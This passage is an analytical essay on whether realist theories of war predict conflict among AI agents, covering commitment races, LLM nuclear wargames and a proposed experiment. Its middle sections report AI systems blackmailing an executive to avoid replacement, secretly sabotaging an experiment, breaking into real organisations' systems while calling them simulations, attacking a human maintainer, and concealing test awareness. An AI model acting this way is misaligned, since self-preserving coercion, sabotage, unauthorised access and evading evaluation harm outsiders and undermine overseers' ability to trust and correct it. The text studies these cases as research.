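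Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can change what its program does without changing what the other player observes, observing programs brings no benefit. The only stable outcomes are those of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. A self-modifying agent would therefore have to show that its present code is peaceful, that it can't rewrite the code after the inspection, and that it has no hidden copy free to act differently. A trusted outsider could check this, perhaps with special hardware, but two sides that gave an outsider that much access would no longer be in complete anarchy.

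Another difficulty is that current AI systems' behaviour comes mostly from trained networks, not short programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner note that the policies of agents trained by reinforcement learning are "neither interpretable nor transparent to other players". A rival could have every number in a network and still be unable to predict what the network would do in a crisis. The rival could test the network instead, but Duclaux and colleagues observe that an agent can behave differently in any situation outside the tests. Testing is a safeguard only if the agent cannot tell the real situation from a test.

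One way around this is for the network to write a short program that makes the decision, as the models did in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment. The rival can then read the program. But the rival also needs to know that the network cannot overrule the program when breaking the agreement becomes worthwhile, and whether it can again depends on the network.

Partial understanding of an opponent might be enough for cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues also ran their eight programs with incomplete information about the opponent. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removed. When programs needed to be 80 percent sure before cooperating, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 47 percent. At 48 percent, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. Programs that had to be certain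 needed complete transparency. This is encouraging, but each program only had to distinguish among eight known programs. A trained network might behave in far more ways, and nobody has a complete list of them.

Openness can also be dangerous, because code that reveals an agent's intentions may also reveal its weaknesses, as Japan's war plans would have in 1904. In the running example, if reading the weaker side's code raised the stronger side's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.7, the weaker side would have to give up another 0.6 points per round to avoid a war. It might prefer to keep its code secret, even though secrecy makes its promises less believable.

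### Racing to commit first

Even if these problems are solved and each side can make binding commitments that the other can verify, those commitments can cause a war that flexible agents would have avoided, because each side wants to commit to a demand first.

In the running example, two flexible sides might settle on 3.6 points per round for the stronger and 2.4 for the weaker. If the stronger side first binds itself to fight unless it gets 3.65, the weaker side is better off accepting the remaining 2.35 than fighting. The weaker side could likewise bind itself to fight unless it gets 2.45. If both bind themselves, they fight, because their demands add up to 6.1 and only 6 points are available. The table gives the stronger side's total first.

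| | Weaker side flexible | Weaker side committed to 2.45 |
|---|---|---|
| **Stronger side flexible** | 360, 240 | 355, 245 |
| **Stronger side committed to 3.65** | 365, 235 | 350, 230 (war) |

These payoffs form a game of Chicken. Each side does best when it alone commits and worst when both do. If neither can see the other's choice in time, there is an equilibrium in which each commits with probability one half. A quarter of such disputes then end in war, even though both sides know the odds and know that better deals exist.

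An agent that can rewrite itself in a moment may be more prone to binding itself to a demand that conflicts with a rival's than a government, whose leaders can usually back down. It also has reason to commit before it has learned much about its rival, because the rival might commit first while it waits. Reading a rival's code protects an agent only if it does so before committing. An agent could try to guard against conflict by making its demand lapse if its rival has already made a conflicting one, but a rival that reads this rule learns that it can win by committing first.

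Commitments can conflict even when neither side is greedy. Two of the strategies in Glass's game punished bad behaviour as well as rewarding good behaviour. One refused to share with players that were generous to exploiters, on the grounds that this generosity helped exploiters survive. The other protected unconditionally generous players by refusing to share with any player that would take from them. Each strategy treated the other as an offender, so they took from each other, although both shared with the strategy that came first. Under strong selection, one of the two rules nearly died out in the simulated populations, and the rule against generosity to exploiters prevailed from about 80 percent of starting points. Both sides lost some points from the clash in that game, but a similar clash between agents bound to punish by force could start a war.

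Commitments that take effect only when both sides accept them avoid this problem. Tewolde and colleagues tested contracts that worked this way, and cite an earlier result that one-sided binding promises of payment fail to produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But joint agreements prevent a race only if neither side has bound itself before the talks begin.

### Agents that cannot change during play

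The main toy experiments cannot show whether self-modification would cause more conflict than it prevents. In DeepMind's apple game, training changed the agents' networks, but neither agent chose its changes or could foresee its rival's, and two hits removed an agent however long it had trained. In Chupilkin's attack-or-wait game, the options and payoffs stayed the same in every period, so no agent had reason to attack early for fear that its rival would grow stronger. In one version, agents could exchange messages but couldn't prove they would keep a promise. The language models in Emergence AI's towns could pass laws and remember grievances, but they couldn't upgrade themselves or let a neighbour inspect their weights.

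Attacks in these games therefore cannot be attempts to stop a rival before it modifies itself to become stronger, and peace in them cannot depend on agents reading each other's code. So the games provide no evidence that self-modification would make AI systems either more dangerous to each other or more trustworthy.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents come closer to self-modification, since they rewrote their programs after studying their rivals'. But a better program did not let an agent eliminate its rival or take a lasting share of the rival's income, and the software always ran the program each agent had submitted. The experiment shows how models use readable code when nobody can swap it for different code. It does not test the situation Fearon and Powell describe, in which an agent promises restraint while weak and can profit by breaking the promise once it is strong.

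## How behaviour changes when the stakes are real

An agent that is beaten in one of these games loses points or a simulated life, and the researchers can always start another run. People who object that these games have no real stakes may mean any of three things: that the agent's reward or continued operation does not depend on the result, that the agent does not believe it does, or that the result affects nobody outside the game.

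An AI system can have reward at stake, believe that something is at stake, or take actions with real consequences, and each of these can happen without the others. DeepMind's apple-gathering agents had reward at stake but held no beliefs about it. A language model that reads a fictional email about its own deletion may act as if the threat were real. In 2026, several models broke into real organisations' systems during exercises, and some described the real internet as a simulation while doing so.

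### What an agent loses when it loses

When an agent in the apple game lost apples because it was hit, training lowered its estimate of the value of the move that had exposed it. Over many games, it could learn to stay out of the line of fire.

When an agent in Emergence AI's Grok town ran out of energy and died, the Grok model was unaffected. Its weights stayed the same, other copies kept running, and no training process lowered its score for the death. A new run of the town would have started with the same character alive. A language model can still act as if death matters, because the prompt describes death as a disaster and the model learned from many stories about people who fear it.

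The difference is whether anyone trains the agent on the outcome. Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning on simulated tasks, where success or failure changes the model. An apple-gathering agent with its learning switched off would lose as little as Grok did. Most of the language-model experiments described so far did not train the model on the outcome, so the attacks show how a model responds to a description of danger but not what it would learn from being in danger.

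### Simulated nuclear crises

The scenario in *AI Arms and Influence*, by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, describes higher stakes than any other experiment covered here. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely modelled on the Cold War superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

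Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 options. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions. The other 21 ranged from diplomatic protest through conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally escalating by one to three steps, and the opponent could not tell that the escalation was an accident.

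The table counts each side of a game separately, so every model has 14 chances to escalate. The win counts exclude games that a model played against itself.

| Model | Reached the level of a limited nuclear strike | Reached the level of threatening cities | All-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
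| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

At least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent). This may slightly overstate how often anyone used a nuclear weapon, because threats against cities rank above limited strikes on the scale, and a side could make such a threat without firing anything. Accidents also raised some of the figures. Gemini chose all-out war once, but both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began as lesser nuclear actions that an accident escalated to all-out war. Threats seldom worked, with opponents de-escalating only 25 percent of the time after a nuclear-level action.

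No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action the models chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 percent of actions. Payne concludes that the models never chose accommodation or withdrawal, only less violence. That is slightly too strong, since a side that has advanced must withdraw to return to where it started.

The scoring partly explains this. In each turn, the side that chose the higher step gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that conceded therefore lost ground unless its opponent conceded at least as much. Heavy fighting wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths carried no penalty, and a nuclear strike on the last turn could win. The scenarios also made backing down look dangerous. In one, allies would defect from a leader who looked weak, and in another,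 failing to strike first meant "certain destruction".

These incentives cannot explain why the models behaved so differently. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went further in 40 turns than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. When Claude played itself, the game crossed the nuclear threshold on turn 4 and was over by turn 7. With a deadline, GPT-5.2's typical peak of escalation rose sharply, from moving nuclear weapons forward to threatening cities. Every model in Chupilkin's attack-or-wait game likewise became more warlike, or stayed at the maximum, when it knew when the game would end. But the deadlines in the nuclear game came with different stories, some about national survival, so the deadlines may not be the only cause of the escalation.

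Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, or that human restraint is more fragile than it seems after eighty years without nuclear war. A simpler possibility is that the models treated the scenario as a game in which nobody dies and the aim is to win.

### Do human players behave as they would in a crisis?

In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. The experts were also playing a game in which they knew nobody would die, so the lack of real casualties cannot by itself explain the gap, although it may affect models and experts differently.

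Some evidence suggests that experts bring their real-world caution into games. For a 2018 article in *International Security*, the political scientist Reid Pauly read declassified records of wargames that American officials and strategists played during the Cold War. He found that the players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents that had none. Real governments have shown similar restraint since 1945. But the players may also have been thinking of their reputations, since colleagues were watching. Historians also cannot rerun a real crisis as a game with the same people to see whether they make the same choices.

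Psychologists can compare hypothetical choices with real ones when the stakes are small. In 2018, Dries Bostyn and colleagues told some volunteers that five mice would receive a painful shock unless the volunteer pressed a button to redirect it to one mouse. Other volunteers only said what they would do. About 84 percent of those who believed the mice were in danger pressed the button, while 66 percent of those imagining the situation said they would. No mouse received a shock. The imagined version understated how readily people would act, but we can't infer from one dilemma about mice whether a nuclear wargame errs in the same direction.

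A wargame with human players at least tests the kind of player whose behaviour it is meant to predict. Researchers who use language models also have to ask how the model interprets the situation.

### Models that suspect a test

The best-known figures on this question come from *Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, which develops Claude. A model managing a fictional company's email learned that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to work out, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or in real use.

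| What Claude Opus 4 stated | Share of 500 samples | Blackmail within that group |
|---|---|---|
| The situation is real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| It is an evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| No conclusion | 13.8% | Not given |

Claude was more than eight times as likely to blackmail the executive when it called the situation real than when it called it a test. If believing the situation was real caused the difference, tests that a model can recognise as tests make it seem much safer than it is.

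But the model, not the researchers, determined which samples would call the situation real, and it did so in the same reasoning in which it decided what to do. Samples already likely to end in blackmail may have been more likely to call the situation real. Anthropic also warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its action.

Asking the question also seems to have changed the model's behaviour. The percentages imply about 80 cases of blackmail among the samples that reached a conclusion. Counting all 69 of the other samples as blackmail would bring the overall rate to only 30 percent. Without the notice, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 86 percent of samples when it faced replacement alone, and in 96 percent when its goals also conflicted with the company's.

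Newer models are better at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models judge whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test (413) or from real use (333). The main score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 50 percent. Scores ranged from 76 percent, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 89 percent, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of the three large American developers scored highest in its family. The researchers asked the models directly, so the scores don't measure how often a model wonders unprompted whether it is being tested.

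Evaluators can check whether a model's written reasoning mentions, unprompted, that it may be in a test, but these mentions are getting harder to interpret. The trade news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, saw GPT-5.6 Sol mention being in an alignment test in 16 percent of samples, down from 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have suspected tests less often, or just mentioned its suspicions less. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing their awareness of being tested. According to its *Scheming research*, the company declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, apparently because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated.

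A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave better. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put each model in a fictional AI laboratory that was about to run an experiment the model had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned that it might be in a test and in 4 of the 8 where it did not, a difference too small to mean anything. Other evidence is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which altering the internal activity linked to test awareness changed behaviour relevant to safety.

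### Real systems treated as a simulation

The 2025 figures suggest that models behave better when they think a situation is fake, but a series of incidents in 2026 suggests the opposite. That September, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The organisers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them online.

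In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 kept describing the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence from the incident separately to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence after only 1 percent of its actions. When the researchers replayed key moments with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model admitted more often that it might be doing harm, but mostly carried on. It gave up its original plan only after an unmistakable statement that the target was on the public internet.

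In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. In replays, further evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice that access was forbidden cut the share of replays in which the model acted against the company from 69 to 23 percent, and a firmer instruction cut it to zero. Lack of permission restrained this model more than the knowledge that real people would be affected.

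Anthropic then recreated the situation in simulations, where Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 percent, respectively. In every harmful run, the model had described something around it as fake. Mythos 5 usually treated the whole environment as fake, but in about a quarter of its harmful runs it treated the computers as real and the people as bots or actors.

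This reverses the pattern of 2025, but the evidence has the same weakness. A model intent on finishing its task may convince itself that it is in a simulation, and the belief would then be an excuse for the attack rather than its cause. The models were also right that the recreations were simulated, and the automated auditor running them was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

Anthropic notes that many of its training tasks take place in simulations, which may lead a model to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. In a small share of training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the website it was using was not real. If training rewards tasks completed this way, the model may carry the habit into situations involving real people.

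### Which way a game misleads

A game may license aggression that an agent would avoid in earnest, and awareness of a test may suppress aggression that would appear in real use. The attack rate in a game cannot show which of these is happening. Let *f* be the share of situations that a model treats as fake. Its overall attack rate is then

*f* × (attack rate when it thinks the situation is fake) + (1 − *f*) × (attack rate when it thinks the situation is real)

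Suppose a model classifies 75 percent of tests and 5 percent of real situations as simulations. The first row of the table uses the blackmail rates from 2025. The second row uses invented rates for a model that attacks only when it classifies the situation as a simulation.

| Effect of thinking the situation is fake | Attacks when it seems fake | Attacks when it seems real | Rate in the test | Rate in real use |
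|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppresses attacks | 6.5% | 55.1% | 19% | 53% |
| Licenses attacks | 25% | 0% | 19% | 1% |

The two models look identical in the test, but one would attack about forty times as often as the other in real use. Even the model that never harms anyone when it classifies a situation as real would do some damage, because it sometimes misclassifies real situations as games.

Whether a model behaves better or worse when it suspects a test probably depends on what it thinks the test is for. In the blackmail scenario, it is likely to suspect a test of its ethics, so it behaves well. In a hacking exercise, the model's task is to break in, and calling the target simulated removes the main reason to stop. A model can also misjudge what the testers want. OpenAI describes how a model might correctly recognise an alignment test that uses dangerous instructions but wrongly conclude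 that following them earns the reward.

By this reasoning, openly competitive games such as Payne's and Chupilkin's are more likely to exaggerate aggression than to hide it, since the models are trying to win a contest in which nobody can be hurt. One exception is GPT-4o, which attacked less when Masumori and Ikegami told it that it was a player in a game.

*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* argues that artificial scenarios are useful because they reveal which framings produce which behaviour. Comparisons between conditions can reveal this, but only if the conditions look equally artificial to the agents. If removing all the food from a simulated world also makes it look more like a test, a change in the attack rate could come from the lack of food or from the agents' suspicion that they are being tested.

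### Agents in real use

Watching deployed agents avoids this problem, because they affect real people and property whatever they believe. Lynch and colleagues describe a case involving an agent running on OpenClaw, software that gives a model broad permissions on someone's computer. The agent submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision.

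Nobody set up that situation as an experiment, so it is better evidence that such behaviour can occur than most of the games provide. It can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because nobody has counted the agents that accepted a rejection quietly. The agent's opponent was also a person, not another AI system. In the four incidents that Anthropic assessed, each model likewise worked alone on an assigned task, and the company found no sign of coordination or of goals beyond the task. These cases show agents harming outsiders, but they reveal little about how agents with rival owners would treat one another.

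Wikipedia's bots are an older example of software agents with different owners getting in each other's way. In 2017, Milena Tsvetkova and colleagues reported that over ten years the average bot on the English Wikipedia had undone other bots' edits 105 times, compared with 3 times for the average human editor. The same year, Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker examined what the bots had been doing and found that most of these reversals were routine maintenance, such as updating links after a page had moved. Counting hostile-looking acts can therefore mislead on a real website as easily as in a simulated town. Wikipedia's administrators could also block any of the bots, so the bots were not operating in anarchy.

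Field records can show how often the opportunity for conflict arises, which games cannot. After the incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training, and found no other case as severe. Few of those transcripts would have involved a model with both a reason to attack an outsider and a way to do it, so the result is less reassuring than the size of the search suggests. To estimate how likely deployed agents are to fight, operators would have to record the occasions when their agents competed with someone else's for the same account, customer or computer, including those that ended without an attack.

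## Experiments that could count for or against realist predictions

Field records can show how often agents get the chance to fight, but it takes an experiment to show whether the same agents would have behaved differently under an authority that enforced their agreements. The nearest precedents are the computer models political scientists have built since the 1970s, in which simulated states conquer one another.

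### Computer models of conquest

Stuart Bremer and Michael Mihalka published an early model in 1977. According to *From Agents to Outcomes* (Pepinsky 2005), a review of such simulations, a state in the model attacks a neighbour with some probability and takes it over if it wins. *Exploring Realpolitik* (Stoll and Cusack 1990) used a simulated world to study how long a system of states lasts, how its members balance against one another and which survive.

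*Emergent Actors in World Politics*, Lars-Erik Cederman's 1997 book, reports a simulation result that is awkward for realists. The model is a 20-by-20 grid of small states, some of which are predators that attack neighbours when their advantage in resources is large enough. The rest are content with what they have. Cederman varied the rules for decisions and for victory, including defensive alliances and an advantage for defence, both of which realists expect to stabilise a system. According to David Lazer's review of the book, both slowed the growth of predators but also held back potential rivals, so once one predator had grown large enough, no other state could stop it. Lazer adds that this might not happen in a world that already consists of a few great powers, which is the world realists write about.

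In *Fortune Favours the Bold*, which simulates wars among states that misjudge their own strength, one state also usually conquered all the others. The researchers varied the size and edges of the map, the number of states, the decisiveness of fighting and the initial spread of confidence, and ran each of the 162 combinations 50 times. Overconfident states came to predominate as long as wars consumed fairly few resources.

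In Cederman's (2001) *Modeling the Self-Organized Criticality of War Size*, a balance of power formed instead. The model began with 900 states, which attacked when they had roughly 2.2 times a neighbour's resources on the shared front. After 500 periods, 66 states remained. Cederman then introduced an innovation that made attacking easier, and by period 10,000 only six states were left, none of them ready to attack. But the model limited conquerors' growth by letting them extract only about a fifth of the resources of distant provinces. Cederman wanted to explain why small wars are so much more common than large ones, which requires a system of many states, and writes that producing such a system required "precise tuning". The model therefore shows that a balance can last under some rules, but not that balances usually form.

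Pepinsky's deeper objection is that such models reflect the theory they are built on and so cannot confirm it. An engineer can trust a simulation of air flowing over a wing because physicists know how air behaves, but someone who simulates states has to take their behaviour from a theory of international relations. If a programmer makes simulated states attack when they are 2.2 times as strong, the model shows what follows from that rule, but not whether real states follow it.

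Learned agents partly avoid this problem because nobody writes their decision rule, but researchers still decide how much reward a victory brings and whether the loser can return. An experiment with learned agents can therefore test whether they behave as realists predict under the conditions realism assumes, but not whether those conditions hold among deployed AI systems.

### One game in sixteen versions

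A suitable game can build on the earlier first-strike example, in which each agent earns 3 points per round, each side loses 10 points in a war, and the winner takes over the loser's income. At a discount factor of 0.9, peace is worth 30 points to each agent. War is worth 26 points to an agent that strikes alone, 20 to each agent if both strike, and 14 to an agent that waits while the other strikes.

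The main thing to vary is enforcement. In every version, the agents can sign a pact not to attack each other. In half the versions, the software blocks any attack that would break a signed pact, and in the other half it does not. It never fines anyone, so peace, victory and defeat each earn the same number of points in both halves. A fine would reduce the payoff from attacking, and a drop in attacks might then show only that agents respond to payoffs. Blocking attacks is technically easy. The software that Akkil and colleagues built for Emergence AI's towns already refuses some commands unless certain conditions hold, whatever the agent argues.

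Researchers would combine enforcement with three other conditions:

- Defeat is either permanent or lasts three rounds.
- Power is either stable or about to shift. If it is about to shift, both agents know that one of them will receive an upgrade next round that lets it win nine wars in ten, whoever strikes first.
- Intentions are either hidden or open. Half of all agents are greedy, meaning that they receive a bonus worth 10 points for eliminating a rival. When intentions are open, each agent can see whether its rival is greedy.

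*Emergent conflict behavior*, a dissertation that simulates bargaining between states, gives some reason to expect power and openness to matter. Shifts in power led its agents to renegotiate, and peaceful regions formed where groups shared information better than their competitors did. Experiments should hold other influences constant, including those that *The Strategy of Conquest* (Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch, 2017) emphasises in its analysis of how empires form: the technology of war, its costs, the resources at stake, alliances and who borders whom. A change in any of these could hide the effect of enforcement.

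Before running the sixteen versions, researchers should work out what agents that maximise their points would do. The table shows this for two ordinary (non-greedy) agents when nobody enforces pacts.

| Defeat | Power | Intentions hidden | Intentions open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | Stable | War | Peace possible |
| Permanent | About to shift | War | War |
| Three rounds | Stable | Peace | Peace |
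| Three rounds | About to shift | Peace | Peace |

Any agent does better to strike if its rival is going to. When defeat is permanent, peace is worth 30, while striking a peaceful rival is worth 26 to an ordinary agent and 32 to a greedy one, which has a chance of a bonus. A greedy agent therefore always does better to strike. When intentions are hidden, an ordinary agent has a 50 percent chance of facing a greedy rival. Striking is the better choice once the chance of being attacked exceeds 40 percent, so the ordinary agent strikes too. Two ordinary agents then fight although both would prefer peace. If they can see each other's intentions, they can hold back.

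Seeing intentions does not prevent an attack when power is about to shift. The declining agent can get 6 points now and 16 more from the next round on, under the most generous terms the stronger agent would still keep after its upgrade. This is worth about 20 points today, which is less than the declining agent can get by striking. But if a beaten agent returns after three rounds, nobody gains by attacking, because even a certain victory brings at most 9 extra points and fighting loses the attacker 10.

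When the software enforces pacts, all eight versions should be peaceful. Even a greedy agent should sign, because signing brings it 30 points, while refusing reveals its intentions and leads to a war worth only 25 to it. An agent about to receive an upgrade should also accept a permanent equal split, because refusing means war before the upgrade arrives. Agents that maximise their points would therefore fight in only three of the sixteen versions.

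Agents that attack when defeat lasts three rounds earn fewer points than they could, so they have either failed to learn the game or are pursuing something other than points. Researchers can check whether trained agents have finished learning by freezing them and training a new agent against them. If the new agent earns more than they do in the same position, the trained agents had not finished learning.

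### A wider choice of actions

In this basic game, agents can only sign, strike or wait, but language models seem to look for other options. When Chupilkin allowed messages, one GPT-5 agent promised never to attack without first declaring "ATTACK NEXT ROUND". That promise would have ruled out surprise attacks if anyone could have relied on it.

A fuller version would let agents build weapons, build defences that help only against an attack, form alliances, offer payments, surrender part of their income and pay to inspect a rival. Alliances need at least three agents. Every action should be available in every version, since extra options might themselves change behaviour. For example, where intentions are hidden, agents could still pay for an inspection, but it would reveal nothing.

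More options also change which outcomes are stable. If agents can offer payments, an ordinary agent that knows its rival is greedy can avoid a war by giving up a little income. The greedy agent needs more than 3.2 points per round to prefer peace, and the ordinary agent needs more than 2.6, so they can agree on any split that gives the greedy one between 3.2 and 3.4. With more agents and actions, researchers would need a computer to search for the equilibria, and there may be several.

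An experiment should make peaceful and aggressive strategies about equally easy to learn, which DeepMind's games did not. Making every action a single command removes the need for good aim, but a network may still take longer to learn to sign and keep a pact than to attack. Researchers can check this by training agents in one practice game that rewards only attacking and another that rewards only peace. They can then adjust the controls until agents learn both at about the same speed.

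### Predictions that separate the theories

All realists should expect fewer attacks when pacts become binding, at least in the three versions where fighting is otherwise advantageous. If binding pacts made no difference there, the result would count against both offensive and defensive realism. A drop in attacks would not distinguish between them or show that either is right, because many other theories also predict less fighting when someone enforces agreements. The main accounts differ more clearly on the following points.

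| Account | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive realism | Without enforcement, agents that are already fairly safe keep paying for more power. | They stop, although they could afford more. |
| Defensive realism | Attacks fall sharply when defences are cheap and easy to tell from weapons, and others ally against an agent that keeps expanding. | Attacks stay as common, or others side with the strongest agent. |
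| Dispositions | Each model keeps roughly its own attack rate whatever the conditions. | Models with very different rates converge when the conditions change. |
| Institutions | A public record of kept and broken pacts reduces attacks even if nobody enforces them. | The record makes no difference until the software blocks attacks. |

The test of offensive realism depends on how much an agent values safety, an assumption that Snyder says Mearsheimer leaves unstated. Suppose an agent earns 3 points per round, has a 1 percent chance of elimination after each round, and can halve that risk by spending half a point per round on weapons. Doing so lowers its expected total from 27.5 points to 23.9, so an agent that cares only about points won't buy the weapons, but one that values security as highly as Mearsheimer's states do will.

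When researchers train agents to maximise points, the rewards they choose determine how much safety is worth to the agents. Experiments with such agents can show whether offensive behaviour earns more points, but not whether AI systems would want security badly enough to behave that way when it doesn't. Language models are more informative on the second question, since any concern they have for survival comes from their earlier training rather than from the experiment's rewards.

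Tests of defensive realism have to run long enough to detect the effect in Cederman's 1997 model. Defences that need few resources might reduce attacks for hundreds of rounds and still leave one agent free to conquer the rest. Researchers should therefore record how many agents survive as well as how often they attack. In *Balance of Power and System Stability* (1998), Van Belle measured stability by the continued survival of all participants in a seven-player simulation of realist politics run over the Internet.

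Dispositions and conditions can both affect whether agents attack, as they did in Chupilkin's attack-or-wait game, so researchers should run every model in every version to estimate the size of each effect. To test institutions, they need eight more versions in which agents can consult a public record but the software never blocks an attack. The record is less likely to restrain agents when defeat is permanent, since breaking a promise does little damage to an agent's reputation if it has no rivals left.

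### Wording, training and unfamiliar partners

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about war and some realist theory, so researchers should describe the same game in several ways. The agents could be states with armies, companies competing for customers, or players called A and B who choose between options X and Y. If removing enforcement leads to attacks only when the agents are described as states, the models are probably imitating their training text. A less familiar description may also make it harder for a model to recognise the game as a test.

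Small networks trained from scratch cannot imitate realist writing, but they also cannot understand a promise as a language model does. A result that appears in both small networks and language models would be much stronger evidence than one that appears in only one of them. Researchers would also need to test language models from several developers and train the small networks many separate times.

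Some simulation results disappear after tiny changes. Lazer recalls Christopher Langton, a founder of artificial life research, asking students to act out a computer simulation on a 10-by-10 grid, with one person as each cell. Someone always made a mistake, and these small errors destroyed the patterns. Researchers could test whether a result about AI conflict is as fragile by replacing one action in fifty with a random one.

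Agents that train only with each other can learn habits that fail with anyone else. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents more than 80 tests for this problem. Developers can train their agents in a game's world for as long as they like. The researchers then put the agents in the same world with partners they have never met, without letting them learn any further. In some tests, the agents under study are a minority and have to adapt to local customs. Other tests make them the majority and check whether a few strangers can disrupt their cooperation. Some fill the world with copies of a single agent to see what would happen if everyone behaved like it.

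Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise the group's total reward often coped worse with new social situations than agents trained to maximise their own. Peace among agents that trained together is therefore weak evidence of how they would treat a rival's agents. Researchers could test this in the conflict game by adding unfamiliar agents, such as one that attacks whenever it is stronger, one that keeps every pact, and one that signs pacts intending to break them. Melting Pot, which tests agents with unfamiliar partners, was expanded in 2022 to more than 250 tests, and a 2024 contest applied the same idea to language-model agents in Concordia, a text-based simulation.

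Researchers should publish their predictions before the first run, together with the game's equilibria, the number of runs and the definition of an attack. Otherwise, they could easily fit realism to almost any result, explaining attacks as the product of anarchy and peace as the product of mutual deterrence.

### How many runs the experiment needs

Suppose researchers want to know whether removing enforcement raises the share of runs that end in an attack from 65 to 80 percent. A standard formula for the number of runs in each condition is

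*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two attack rates. The figure 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that does not exist to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives the experiment an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it does exist. For 0.65 and 0.80, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.3875 / 0.0225, or about 135 runs per condition. Smaller differences take many more.

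| Attack rate with enforcement | Attack rate without enforcement | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 90% | 40 |
| 65% | 80% | 135 |
| 65% | 75% | 325 |
| 65% | 70% | 1,372 |

An experiment with 80 games per condition, the number Chupilkin used, would detect a rise from 65 to 80 percent only about 58 percent of the time.

The full design compares eight pairs of versions, each pair having one version with enforcement and one without. If enforcement had no effect, eight tests at the 5 percent level would produce at least one false alarm about a third of the time. Reducing that chance to 5 percent requires a stricter standard for each test, and therefore about 220 runs per version, or 3,520 in total. Pooling the eight pairs would take far fewer runs, but it would hide the pattern that makes the experiment useful, which is that points-maximising agents should respond to enforcement in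 only three of the eight pairs.

These figures assume that the runs are independent, meaning that once we know the condition, knowing one run's result doesn't help us predict another's. Agents in the same run influence each other, so a town of ten agents counts as one observation. Separate runs must not share memories, partners or outside events. Akkil and colleagues gave their towns live news and New York weather, so one headline could have affected several towns, though researchers can switch these feeds off.

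For trained agents, independence usually means training a new group from a new random start. A thousand games with one trained group show how that group behaves, but another group might have learned different habits under the same conditions. Suppose the correlation between the results of games played by the same group is 0.5. Then *m* games from one group are worth

*m* / (1 + 0.5(*m* − 1))

independent runs. Twenty games are worth 1.9, and no number of games is worth as much as 2. To get the equivalent of 135 independent runs, researchers would have to train at least 68 groups in each condition, however many games each group played.

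In experiments with language models, such as Chupilkin's games, repeated runs of one model are evidence only about that model. Several models from one developer provide less evidence than the same number from different developers, because they probably share data and training methods.

### What the design leaves out, and the danger of running it

Real authorities can make mistakes, take sides and pursue their own interests. The enforcer in this design is software with none of these flaws, so the experiment would probably overstate how much peace an actual court or government could bring. The design also leaves out the people behind the agents. Pepinsky criticises simulations of world politics for including only states, when many scholars believe that the companies, voters and officials within states affect what causes war. AI systems similarly have owners, customers and regulators who might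 start or stop a conflict.

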